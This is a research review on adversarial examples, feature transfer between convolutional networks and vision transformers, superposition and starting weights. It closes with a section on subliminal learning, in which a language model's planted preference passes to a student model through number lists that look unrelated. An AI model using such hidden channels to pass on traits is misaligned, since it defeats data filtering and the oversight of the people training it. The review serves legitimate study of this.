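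Some architectures cannot do this. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from small patches of the image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, its top five predictions included the correct class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images. When both models were trained and tested on the painted versions, the BagNet's score fell to 10.0%, while the normal ResNet-50 scored 79.0%.

Later work disagrees on whether self-attention reduces texture bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had less texture bias, but that replacing convolution with self-attention made no substantial difference. Other researchers found less texture bias in vision transformers and attributed this to attention across the whole image.

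Two recent papers question the test. One of them, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), points out that the transferred textures also contain colour and pieces of outlines, and fill the background as well as the object. The people in the original study also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

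*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that a ratio of shape to texture answers does not show how often a network recognises either. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When CNNs could choose any ImageNet class, they recognised the shape in 4% of the mixed images and the texture in 21%. On Kim and colleagues' own images, which each show a single clear cue, the averages were 46% for shape and 63% for texture. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the single-cue images come from different classes than the mixed ones, chosen because either shape or texture identifies them well.

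Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and converted images to greyscale to remove colour. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each network kept. The first four networks are convolutional and the other three are vision transformers. CLIP learned from images paired with captions.

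| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
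| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, not texture. But the columns are not equally severe tests. By their measurements, a filter setting close to the one in this experiment left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. This difference may explain some of the basic ResNet-50's gap between 79.5% and 27.6%. Comparisons within a column are safer, because every network was tested on the same images.

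Those comparisons suggest that training has more influence than architecture. When local shape was disrupted, better training raised the ResNet-50's score from 27.6% to 61.8% without changing its architecture. The basic vision transformer, ViT, scored only slightly higher, at 63.6%. But part of the improvement may come from modern training methods that cover up pieces of the training images, which also prepares a network for shuffled pieces.

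Architecture may still account for some of the difference. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, both compact convolutional networks, scored only 24.0% and 21.7% when local shape was disrupted. However, Burgert and colleagues used existing trained models for all but the basic ResNet-50, and these differed in training recipe, size and, in some cases, training data. They acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically separated the effects of architecture and training. Kim and colleagues also report trade-offs between shape and texture that depend on the architecture.

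Which features a network uses also depends on its training data. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with the same basic procedure on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. The networks for photographs lost the most accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Most of the networks for medical images depended heavily on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images lost far more accuracy than the others when texture was reduced.

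## Do different architectures have different adversarial features?

Researchers can test how much a network relies on texture or shape by smoothing away a photograph's texture or shuffling its shapes, then measuring how much accuracy the network loses. This is harder to do for the patterns behind adversarial examples, because nobody has a list of them to remove. Researchers usually compare architectures through transfer instead, by testing whether adversarial examples made for one network (the source) also fool another (the destination). An adversarial example should transfer if it works by changing a feature that both networks rely on.

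### What transfer measures

An untargeted test counts any wrong answer from the destination network as a success. This is a loose standard, because the perturbation may damage the image in a way that would confuse most networks, or the destination may have misclassified the original image too. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions. Many untargeted attacks, including some that rarely fooled a vision transformer, scored around 40% against an adversarially trained network. That network presumably misclassifies about 40% of the images without any attack.

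In a targeted test, the destination network must output the same wrong class that the attacker chose for the source network. With a thousand ImageNet classes, this seldom happens by accident, and most of the targeted attacks in the same benchmark scored below 1% against the adversarially trained network. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that targeted transfer is better for comparing features. When a targeted attack transfers, the two networks probably rely on similar information and use it in the same way.

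Either kind of test needs a baseline. Two ResNets that start from different weights don't share all their weaknesses, so a low transfer rate from a ResNet to a transformer is hard to interpret without the rate from one ResNet to another. Only the shortfall below that baseline can be due to architecture, and only if the training was otherwise the same. Nakkiran's examples fooled one ResNet-18 but almost never another, so transfer can be very low even between models with the same architecture.

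### Sixty-nine image classifiers

The largest comparison with such a baseline is by Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They took 69 ImageNet classifiers from a public library, all with an accuracy between 79% and 83%, and made untargeted examples for each one. For every pair of networks A and B, they calculated

similarity = log( 100 × share of examples made for one network that fool the other )

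The share is an average over both directions, and it includes only images that both networks classify correctly without an attack. If every example transfers, the similarity is log 100, or about 4.6. Scores from several other attacks correlated highly with these, so the ranking of the pairs depends little on the attack.

Hwang and colleagues also compared networks with the same architecture but different training. The table gives the average similarity and, in brackets, the corresponding transfer rate.

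| What differs between the two networks | Both ResNet-50 | Both ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime, such as data augmentation or the type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across all pairs of the 69 architectures, the average was 2.73, or about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture makes networks more different than training does. Starting weights and hyperparameters cannot explain a drop from nearly 70% to 15%. But the researchers acknowledge that the library networks also came with different training recipes, and a change of regime alone brought the rate below a third. It is therefore uncertain how much of the drop is due to architecture. We also can't simply subtract one effect from the other, because some of the regimes in the table, such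 as self-supervised learning, are more unusual than the differences between most of the 69.

To find out which design choices matter, the researchers described each network by 13 components and trained a model to predict the similarity of two networks from the components in which they differed. They then scrambled one component at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The basic type of network (convolutional, transformer, or a design that mixes patches with fully connected layers) mattered most. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as the activation function, the normalisation layers or the presence of attention. Depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately and needs less computation than standard convolution, made little difference. The components tend to occur together. Most transformers, for example, have an input layer that cuts the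 image into patches. The ranking is therefore only a rough guide to which components cause networks to be similar or different.

When Hwang and colleagues sorted the 69 networks into ten clusters by similarity, the clusters did not cleanly separate convolutional networks from transformers. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, was grouped with transformers such as Swin, which also cut their input into patches. A vision transformer with unusually large patches was placed in a cluster of mostly convolutional networks.

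The input layer also visibly affects the perturbations. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) shows perturbations with a grid that matches the patches of the transformer they target. The grid is stronger for DeiT, which has no convolutional component, than for XCiT, which is partly convolutional. As described earlier, small convolutional filters are associated with high-frequency perturbations. Neither pattern proves that the networks rely on different features, because differences in the first layer alone could make attacks on a shared feature look different.

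The differences also seem to matter for ordinary images. Hwang and colleagues averaged the outputs of each of the 2,346 possible pairs of models and found that less similar pairs tended to gain more accuracy, though the correlation between similarity and gain was only −0.32. Combining different architectures helped considerably more than combining differently trained versions of one architecture, as one would expect if the architectures had learned partly different useful features.

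### When transfer fails

In 2021, Springer and colleagues made targeted adversarial examples for a ResNet-50, changing each pixel by up to 16 out of 255, and tested them on other ImageNet networks. They then repeated the test with examples made for "slightly robust" ResNet-50s, which were adversarially trained against very small perturbations. The table shows how often the destination network predicted the attacker's chosen class. All three rows use the same loss function, the one of three that worked best for the standard ResNet-50.

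| Source | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50-V2 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 40.0% | 15.3% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Trained against perturbations of length 0.1 | 84.0% | 78.8% | 64.5% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Trained against perturbations of length 1 | 67.0% | 62.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The ViT is the same network in the first and second rows, so it must already have relied on features that a ResNet-50 can learn, even though the attack from the standard ResNet-50 failed to exploit them. The first row therefore doesn't show that convolutional networks and transformers have almost no adversarial features in common, although Springer and colleagues took it to suggest that their features are largely different. The results for ResNet-50-V2 support this reading. ResNet-50-V2 is a revised version of the source's design and the closest thing in the table to a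 same-architecture baseline, but the standard source fooled it less often than it fooled VGG-16.

An adversarial attack can fail to transfer between two networks even when they share a feature. Suppose p and q measure two perpendicular patterns in an image, the source network outputs 10p + q, and the destination network outputs q. The most efficient attack of length 1 on the source changes p by 0.995 and q by only 0.1, so the destination's output barely changes. If slightly robust training removes the source's dependence on p, the most efficient attack changes only q and moves the destination's output ten times as far.

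Springer and colleagues explain the drop at higher robustness in much the same way. Beyond some point, the source model ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use, so attacks on it no longer change those features.

They also tested internal features. They perturbed an image until the source's next-to-last layer had almost the same activations as it did for a second, unrelated image, then measured how similar the destination's next-to-last-layer activations were for the two images. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity for the ViT was 0.07 with the standard source, 0.21 with a source trained against perturbations of length 0.5, and 0.09 with one trained against perturbations of length 5. For VGG-16, the figures were 0.33, 0.52 and 0.33. For every destination, similarity rose and then fell as the source was trained against larger perturbations. This pattern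 is more informative than the levels, which are not comparable between destinations. CLIP scored 0.53 with the standard source even though that source's targeted examples almost never fooled it, so CLIP's activations are probably fairly similar for any two images.

These results leave open whether the standard ResNet-50 uses the features it shares with the ViT or learns them only when its training changes. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues helps to settle this. They kept a standard ResNet-50 as the source and the same perturbation limit of 16/255, and changed only how the attack optimised the perturbation. Across one group of nine targeted attacks, success ranged from 0.9% to 41.5% on a ViT, from 6.2% to 80.5% on VGG-16, and from 4.3% to 84.3% on Swin. The weakest and the strongest attacks both fooled the ResNet-50 itself every time. So the standard ResNet-50 does depend on features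 that a transformer also uses, but most attacks can fool it without changing them.

A transfer rate is therefore closer to a lower limit on what two networks share than to a measurement of it. The 3.9% from 2021 would have been weak evidence that ViTs lack a ResNet's adversarial features even if nobody had improved on it since. Still, a gap remains. With the strongest attack in that group, a ResNet-50's examples fooled Swin or VGG-16 about twice as often as the plain ViT. The gap could reflect a real difference between architectures, or a difference in how that particular ViT was trained.

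### Sources and destinations from both families

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested transfer in both directions. They collected standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 ImageNet architectures, then chose four small ones as sources (three convolutional networks and a ViT) and eight large ones as destinations (seven convolutional networks and a ViT). They used untargeted attacks, again with changes of up to 16 out of 255.

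The table gives the destinations' accuracy under attack, averaged from the results for individual pairs, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer. Without an attack, the standard convolutional destinations averaged 77.5% and the standard ViT scored 83.8%. The adversarially trained versions scored 63.8% and 68.2%, respectively.

| Source and destination | Both standard | Robust source, standard destination | Both robust |
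|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 27.3% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| Convolutional to ViT | 52.4% | 34.7% | 19.3% |
| ViT to convolutional | 41.1% | 34.3% | 23.8% |
| ViT to ViT | 33.9% | 39.5% | 6.9% |

As in 2021, robust convolutional sources did better than standard ones, especially against the ViT. Awad and colleagues think this is because adversarial training makes networks of every design rely more on the same meaningful parts of an object. They base this partly on maps of the pixels that influenced a DenseNet's answer. The adversarially trained version responded to the head, body and legs of an ostrich, while the standard version responded to feathers and patches of background.

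The differences between families remained, however. When the source and target networks were both robust, attacks from convolutional networks left the ViT about ten percentage points more accurate than they left other convolutional networks. Attacks from the small ViT left convolutional networks about 17 points more accurate than the large ViT. If robust training had made all the networks rely on the same features in the same way, the family of the source should hardly have mattered.

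This evidence is also limited because each ViT-to-ViT figure comes from a single pair, and the two families used different optimisers and training schedules. The study includes no pairs that differ only in their starting weights.

At the other extreme, *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers with no learned image features. Their only input was a set of hand-designed measurements of how strongly edges run in each direction in each part of the image. These classifiers still lost between 17% and 59% of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 images perturbed to fool a VGG-16, with pixel values changed by up to 4 out of 255. An AlexNet, a small convolutional network, lost about 14%.

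The experiment does not establish that hand-designed edge counts contain the same non-robust features as a VGG-16. The researchers tested the classifiers on altered versions of their own training images, which some classifiers had largely memorised. One scored 74.3% on the unaltered training images but only 33.4% on held-out images in cross-validation. Any change to a memorised image may stop the classifier from matching it. Memorisation cannot explain all of the results, because a linear classifier that scored about the same on training and held-out images (42.0% and 41.3%) also fell to 27.4% on the altered ones. But the researchers did not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size, and the attacks were untargeted. A crude one-step attack also did more damage than a careful iterative one in all 32 combinations of classifier and settings. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the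 iterative attack is fitted too closely to the VGG-16, but general damage to the edges would produce the same result.

### Do robust networks learn the same features?

Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that adversarially trained networks learn much the same features whatever their architecture, starting weights or training settings. In their words, "if you've trained one, you've trained them all". Their evidence came from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

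A baseline from a single architecture makes it plausible that different architectures have different adversarial features. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) adjusted random noise until one ResNet-18 responded to it almost as it did to a real CIFAR-10 image. They then measured how similarly a second ResNet-18, with different starting weights, responded to the two images. Two ordinary networks scored about 0.6 out of 1, and two adversarially trained ones scored 0.93 to 0.94.

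The usual method, which compares the two networks' activations on real images, gave 0.97 for the ordinary pair and 0.94 for the robust one. It did not reveal the difference between the pairs because many features occur together in real images, and two networks can respond similarly for different reasons. Nanda and colleagues also found that networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, tended to share more with one another than with other designs. Robust networks did not share everything either, since the scores fell below 0.1 for the robust pair as well when the researchers looked for images that the first network confused and the second told apart.

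Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) re-examined the claim in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, using different architectures, four similarity measures instead of mainly one, and three datasets. On the full ImageNet, they confirmed that the networks' internal activations became more similar by all four measures as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant trend.

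As robustness increased, pairs of ImageNet networks agreed less often on the class of an ordinary photograph. Robust networks make more mistakes, which gives them more chances to disagree, but Klabunde and colleagues found that the networks agreed far less often than their accuracies would allow.

They then used images that contain only the features one network responds to, made in much the same way as the "robust" training set of 2019. A second network that relies on different features should not recognise these images. Agreement between networks on these images rose with robustness for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but clear differences remained.

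The two findings are consistent if robust networks extract increasingly similar features but weight them differently. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreements to the final layer, which turns features into a class, and found that retraining only this layer made the networks' predictions more alike. So robust networks converge somewhat in which features they learn, but less in how they use them.

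Even complete convergence would not answer the 2019 question, because adversarial training discourages non-robust features. A ResNet and a transformer could agree perfectly after adversarial training and might still pick up quite different non-robust features in ordinary training.

### Interference between stored features

In another explanation of adversarial examples, the weakness lies in how a network stores its features, and the features themselves can be perfectly sensible. A layer with d units can hold d features without any overlap by giving each a direction perpendicular to the others. If the layer stores more than d features, which researchers call superposition, some directions must overlap. When the network reads feature j, it gets

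aⱼ + Σ aᵢ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, with the sum running over all the other features i

Here aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and vᵢ is its direction, scaled to length 1. The sum is interference, which usually stays small because few features are present in any one image. But an attacker can change many features slightly so that the interference adds up.

Suppose a network has to identify the largest of four quantities, a₁ to a₄, but has only two dimensions to store them. It stores a₁ and a₃ in opposite directions along one axis, and a₂ and a₄ in opposite directions along the other. Its score for class 1 is a₁ − a₃, and its score for class 2 is a₂ − a₄. On the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2), these scores are 0.4 and 0.3, so the network correctly outputs class 1. An attacker raises a₃ to 0.3 and lowers a₄ to 0.1. a₁ is still the largest, but the scores become 0.3 and 0.4, so the network outputs class 2.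 If the network had four dimensions, one for each quantity, the attack would not change either score.

A second network might store the same four quantities but pair 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. On the same attack, its score for class 1 rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and its score for class 2 falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so the attack strengthens its correct prediction. In the earlier example with p and q, transfer failed because the source had an extra feature. Here, the two networks have learned exactly the same features, and transfer fails only because they arrange those features differently.

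In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature appeared rarely, the networks stored more features and became easier to attack. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced vulnerability and the number of features stored.

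Superposition can't be measured directly in a realistic network because nobody knows the full set of features, so Gorton and Lewis looked for an indirect sign of it. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few components at a time, on ImageNet ResNet-18s. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for more robust networks, as expected if those networks had less superposition. But a robust network that has dropped its non-robust features also has fewer features to store, so the result also fits the 2019 account and does not show that interference caused the vulnerability.

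Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested transfer directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their networks compressed the input through a narrow layer, then identified which of several classes had the most evidence in it. Perturbations calculated from the arrangement of the stored features closely matched the actual attacks, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

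They then varied the statistics of the data while keeping the architecture and task the same. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the seven classes in different ways, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, every network found nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. The transfer rate changed because the data determined how freely each network could arrange its features.

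Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final one. The overlap between two classes in the final layer should predict how much an attack on one class also disturbs the other. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The network with two dimensions was also much less accurate on unaltered images, at 58.7% against 89.3%. Strong weight decay, which keeps weights small, had a similar effect on networks without the narrow layer, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The mechanism clearly operates in networks with limited space to represent features. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not that it is necessary, and they say it may be secondary in other networks.

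On this account, whether a feature is robust depends on where the network stores it, so the same feature could be robust in one architecture and non-robust in another. Width would matter a good deal because it sets how many directions are available. A ResNet-18, for example, uses 512 dimensions to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes. However, the transfer rates of 5% to 98% come from pairs of identical small networks, so it is still a guess that differences in storage explain the low transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

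Interference doesn't rule out useful non-robust features either. In the four-quantity example, the most efficient attack from class 1 to class 2 raises the second and third quantities and lowers the first and fourth, all by the same amount. Half of this change is interference, but the other half is real evidence for class 2 that another network could learn from. Gorton and Lewis explain the success of the 2019 relabelled training sets in a similar way. Crawford and colleagues have since reproduced that success on CIFAR-10, so any account of adversarial examples has to be consistent with it.

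### Training one architecture on another's perturbations

Testing what a second architecture can learn from the perturbations is more direct than testing whether they fool it. Ilyas and colleagues did this with five architectures, all of them convolutional networks. The same method would work between a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

An experimenter would build two relabelled training sets from the same images, one with perturbations from a ResNet-50 and one with perturbations from a ViT. In both, the visible content would point to the wrong class, as in the fixed relabelling described earlier. The experimenter would then train newly initialised ResNet-50s and ViTs on each set and measure their accuracy on ordinary test images. The baselines would be the two cases in which a network trains on perturbations from its own architecture.

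If each architecture learned well from its own kind of perturbation and poorly from the other's, that would be good evidence that the two pick up different non-robust features. If the ViTs did worse on both sets, they might just learn more slowly. If both architectures learned well from the ResNet's perturbations but only the ViTs learned from the ViT's, the ViT would have features that the ResNet lacks. Repeating the experiment with several source networks of each kind would help separate the effects of architecture from those of a single training run.

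Such a test would also avoid the main weakness of transfer rates. An attack on a source network may leave a shared feature unchanged, or may fail to transfer because the destination network represents the feature differently. A network trained on the perturbations can learn its own representation of whatever features they contain. The test would still miss any feature that the original attack did not change, so its results would still depend on the choice of attack.

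A brief literature search found no study of this test between convolutional networks and transformers, though one may exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* transfers perturbations between training objectives, which is a different comparison. The experiment should be feasible even on a small dataset, because the vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 89.3% accuracy.

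## How much depends on the training method and starting weights?

Training a vision transformer on a ResNet's perturbations would change the architecture and keep the training objective the same. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* describes an experiment closer to the reverse. The researchers rebuilt images from the learned features of an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done for their "robust" and "non-robust" sets. They then trained new networks on the two sets with four objectives:

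- supervised learning, where the network predicts the label
- contrastive learning, where it gives similar activations to two altered copies of the same image and different activations to copies of different images
- masked-image modelling, where it fills in hidden patches of an image
- diffusion, where it removes noise that the researchers added

Only supervised learning uses labels. To compare the objectives, the researchers froze each trained network and fitted a linear classifier to its activations, using the labels of the images in the same set. They defined

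relative usefulness = (test accuracy after training on the rebuilt images) / (test accuracy after training on the original images)

with the same objective in both cases. A score of 1 means that the rebuilt images teach the network as much as the originals do. The overall score is the lowest of the four, so a feature must work with every objective to score well.

| Dataset | Robust features, lowest score | Non-robust features, lowest score |
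|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.672 | 0.134 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.141 with diffusion. The paper also lists 0.074 for contrastive learning, which is below the 0.134 it gives as its lowest score, so one of these figures must be wrong. Random guessing would score a little over 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and a few hundredths at most on Tiny-ImageNet, so non-robust features stayed above chance, but they lost most of their usefulness under some objectives.

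The researchers also made non-robust sets from networks trained without labels. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

| Objective of the source network | Supervised student | Contrastive student | Masked-image student | Diffusion student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

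Each set worked best for a student trained with the same objective as the set's source, although the contrastive student did almost as well as the masked-image student on the masked-image set. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one objective rather than "real" features.

### Does failure under another objective make a feature unreal?

The network often changed along with the objective. According to the paper's appendix, masked-image modelling used a small vision transformer, diffusion used a U-Net, and supervised and contrastive learning both used a ResNet-18, though the main text mentions a ResNet-50 for supervised learning. The low scores for masked-image modelling and diffusion could partly reflect architecture. The gap between 18.7% and 60.0% in the first row of the table above is better evidence for the influence of the objective, because the appendix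 lists the same architecture for both students. However, those students also differed in training length, with 2,000 passes through the data for the contrastive one and 50 for the supervised one.

The way the images were made also favours robust features. The researchers put no limit on changes to the robust images, but restricted changes to the non-robust images to a length of 0.5. A non-robust image therefore still looks like the random photograph it started from, which is unrelated to its label, and only the faint perturbation matches the label. A network trained without labels can meet its objective using the visible content, so training does little to make it learn the perturbation.

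The two-coordinate example shows how this can happen even with a perfect feature. x₁ has size 1 and agrees with the label nine times in ten, while x₂ always equals 0.05 times the label. Suppose a network has to compress both coordinates into one number and then rebuild them. Its average squared error is at most 0.0025 if it keeps only x₁, but at least 0.36 if it keeps only x₂, because x₂ contains no information about when x₁ disagrees with the label. The network will therefore store almost nothing but x₁, and a linear classifier on top of it will be right 90% of the time, whereas a supervised network could use x₂ and be right every time.

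By the 2019 definitions, x₂ is a useful feature whatever the compressing network does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* uses a stricter standard, under which a feature has to help with every objective on a chosen list. Whether a feature is "real" then depends on the list, and adding a fifth objective could disqualify it without any change to the data. The standard may still be sensible for someone who wants general-purpose representations. The experiments are good evidence that the objective affects which non-robust features a network learns, but they don't show that those features fail to predict labels.

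The study also found that adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network when all three had supervised training, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when they had the same architecture. The researchers infer that the objective matters much more than the architecture. However, all three supervised networks are convolutional, so the comparison covers a wide range of objectives but a narrow range of architectures.

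Part of the gap also came from the choice of attack on the contrastive network. The standard contrastive attack lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which only pushed the activations for the altered image away from those for the original, lowered it to 33.2%. An attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%.

### How robust is the "robust" set?

The researchers also used AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks, to test whether ordinary training on robust images produces robust networks. A supervised network kept 18.9% accuracy against perturbations of length 0.5, only slightly below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported for that length. Accuracy fell to 12.4% when the attacker could instead change every pixel value by up to 4 out of 255. These perturbations can have a length of up to 0.87, so they can be larger as well as different in shape.

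Robustness was even lower on images rebuilt from a classifier adversarially trained against this second kind of attack. Accuracy was 3.5% for the supervised network and 0.2% for the worst of the four objectives. Little of the protection from the "robust" images therefore carries over to other objectives.

The training method greatly affected robustness, even with the same images and objective. Without data augmentation, the supervised network had 8.2% accuracy against perturbations of length 0.5. Randomly flipping and shifting the training images raised this to 19.5%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose only from 77.8% to 81.8%. Two studies of the same architecture and images could therefore report robust accuracies that differ by a factor of two if only one used augmentation.

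### Learning the starting weights

Most comparisons between architectures use random starting weights. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, asked how much of the difference remains when each architecture gets starting weights that suit the task. They found those weights by meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. For each task, the network takes one step from its starting weights θ:

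θ′ = θ − α · (gradient of the loss on a few training examples)

Meta-learning then adjusts θ to lower the loss of θ′ on other examples from the same task. It also adjusts α, which holds a separate step size for every weight.

Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 models, which included fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. One task was to learn a rule such as "red and square" from a few labelled pictures of simple objects. Another used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and required a network to recognise 20 new characters from five examples of each. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same architectures from random weights for up to 200 steps.

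| Task and starting weights | Fully connected | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from 10 pictures, random | 77.5% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 80.7% |
| Rules from 10 pictures, meta-learned | 93.5% | 93.7% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Omniglot, random | 28.5% | 73.6% | 8.3% | 11.9% |
| Omniglot, meta-learned | 75.3% | 94.9% | 26.0% | 89.6% |
| Omniglot, meta-learned on ancient alphabets only | 60.1% | 89.8% | 10.7% | 55.4% |

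On the rules, the gap between the best and worst architectures shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 1.1. On Omniglot, the transformer trailed the convolutional network by 62 points with random starting weights and by 5 with meta-learned ones. But the LSTM did not catch up, trailing by 65 points with random weights and 69 with meta-learned ones. Architecture also mattered more when the meta-training tasks were less varied. With only ancient alphabets in meta-training, the transformer dropped by 34 points and the convolutional network by 5.

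In a third task, modular arithmetic, a network had to predict the remainder after dividing a number by an unknown divisor. Meta-training on odd divisors sharply reduced all four architectures' errors on even ones. With 20 examples given as images, errors ranged from 0.9 to 2.5 after meta-training, compared with 8.8 to 35.4 after ten steps from random weights. The worst meta-trained architecture still had nearly three times the error of the best.

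When the meta-training used divisors up to 20 and the test used 21 to 40, every architecture failed. With 20 examples, the meta-learned weights gave errors between 62 and 89, while ten training steps from random weights gave errors between 49 and 60. The meta-learned weights were a worse starting point because, as plots for one LSTM show, the network kept fitting curves like those for the divisors in its meta-training, even when the examples clearly pointed to a different divisor.

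Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights, except when a network has to generalise far beyond its earlier tasks. This agrees with Abbe and Sandon's theorem that, with suitable starting weights, gradient descent can learn anything an efficient algorithm can. However, the study doesn't isolate starting weights completely, because meta-learning also tuned the step sizes. The meta-learned weights contain information from thousands of earlier tasks, so a transformer that matches a convolutional network has had far more data than one that starts from random weights. The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show which features the networks used.

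### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In language models, shared starting weights can matter even more. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a preference from text that seems unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

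Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a preference for cats. The base model named cats in 3.1% of its answers. This rose to 91.1% in a student trained on numbers from the teacher with the cat preference, but was 2.9% in a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the increase.

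In the early experiments, the preference passed from teacher to student only when both had the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls* that it did not pass, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues explained this with an argument about gradients, which is easiest to follow in their small image experiment. Each network has one output for each of the ten MNIST digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of pure noise. The student learns to classify digits even though it never sees a digit or a label.

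Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the argument in formulas. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after training. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra outputs have changed by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each extra output responds to each weight. The student's first gradient step towards matching those outputs is proportional to

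JᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with Δ is the squared length of JΔ, which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the direction the teacher moved, unless the teacher's training left the extra outputs unchanged. If the teacher took one small gradient step on the digits, Δ is a direction that lowers the digit loss, so the student's step lowers it too.

A network with a single adjustable weight w shows why the starting weights have to match. Let the class score be wx and the extra output 2wx, and let the teacher and student both start at w = 0.1. The teacher learns to give x = 1 a positive score and ends at w = 1, so its extra output on x = 1 is 2. The student matches this by raising its w to 1, so its class score also becomes 1. If a different random start had given the student an extra output of −2wx, it could match the teacher's 2 only by moving w to −1, which would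 make its class score −1, the wrong answer.

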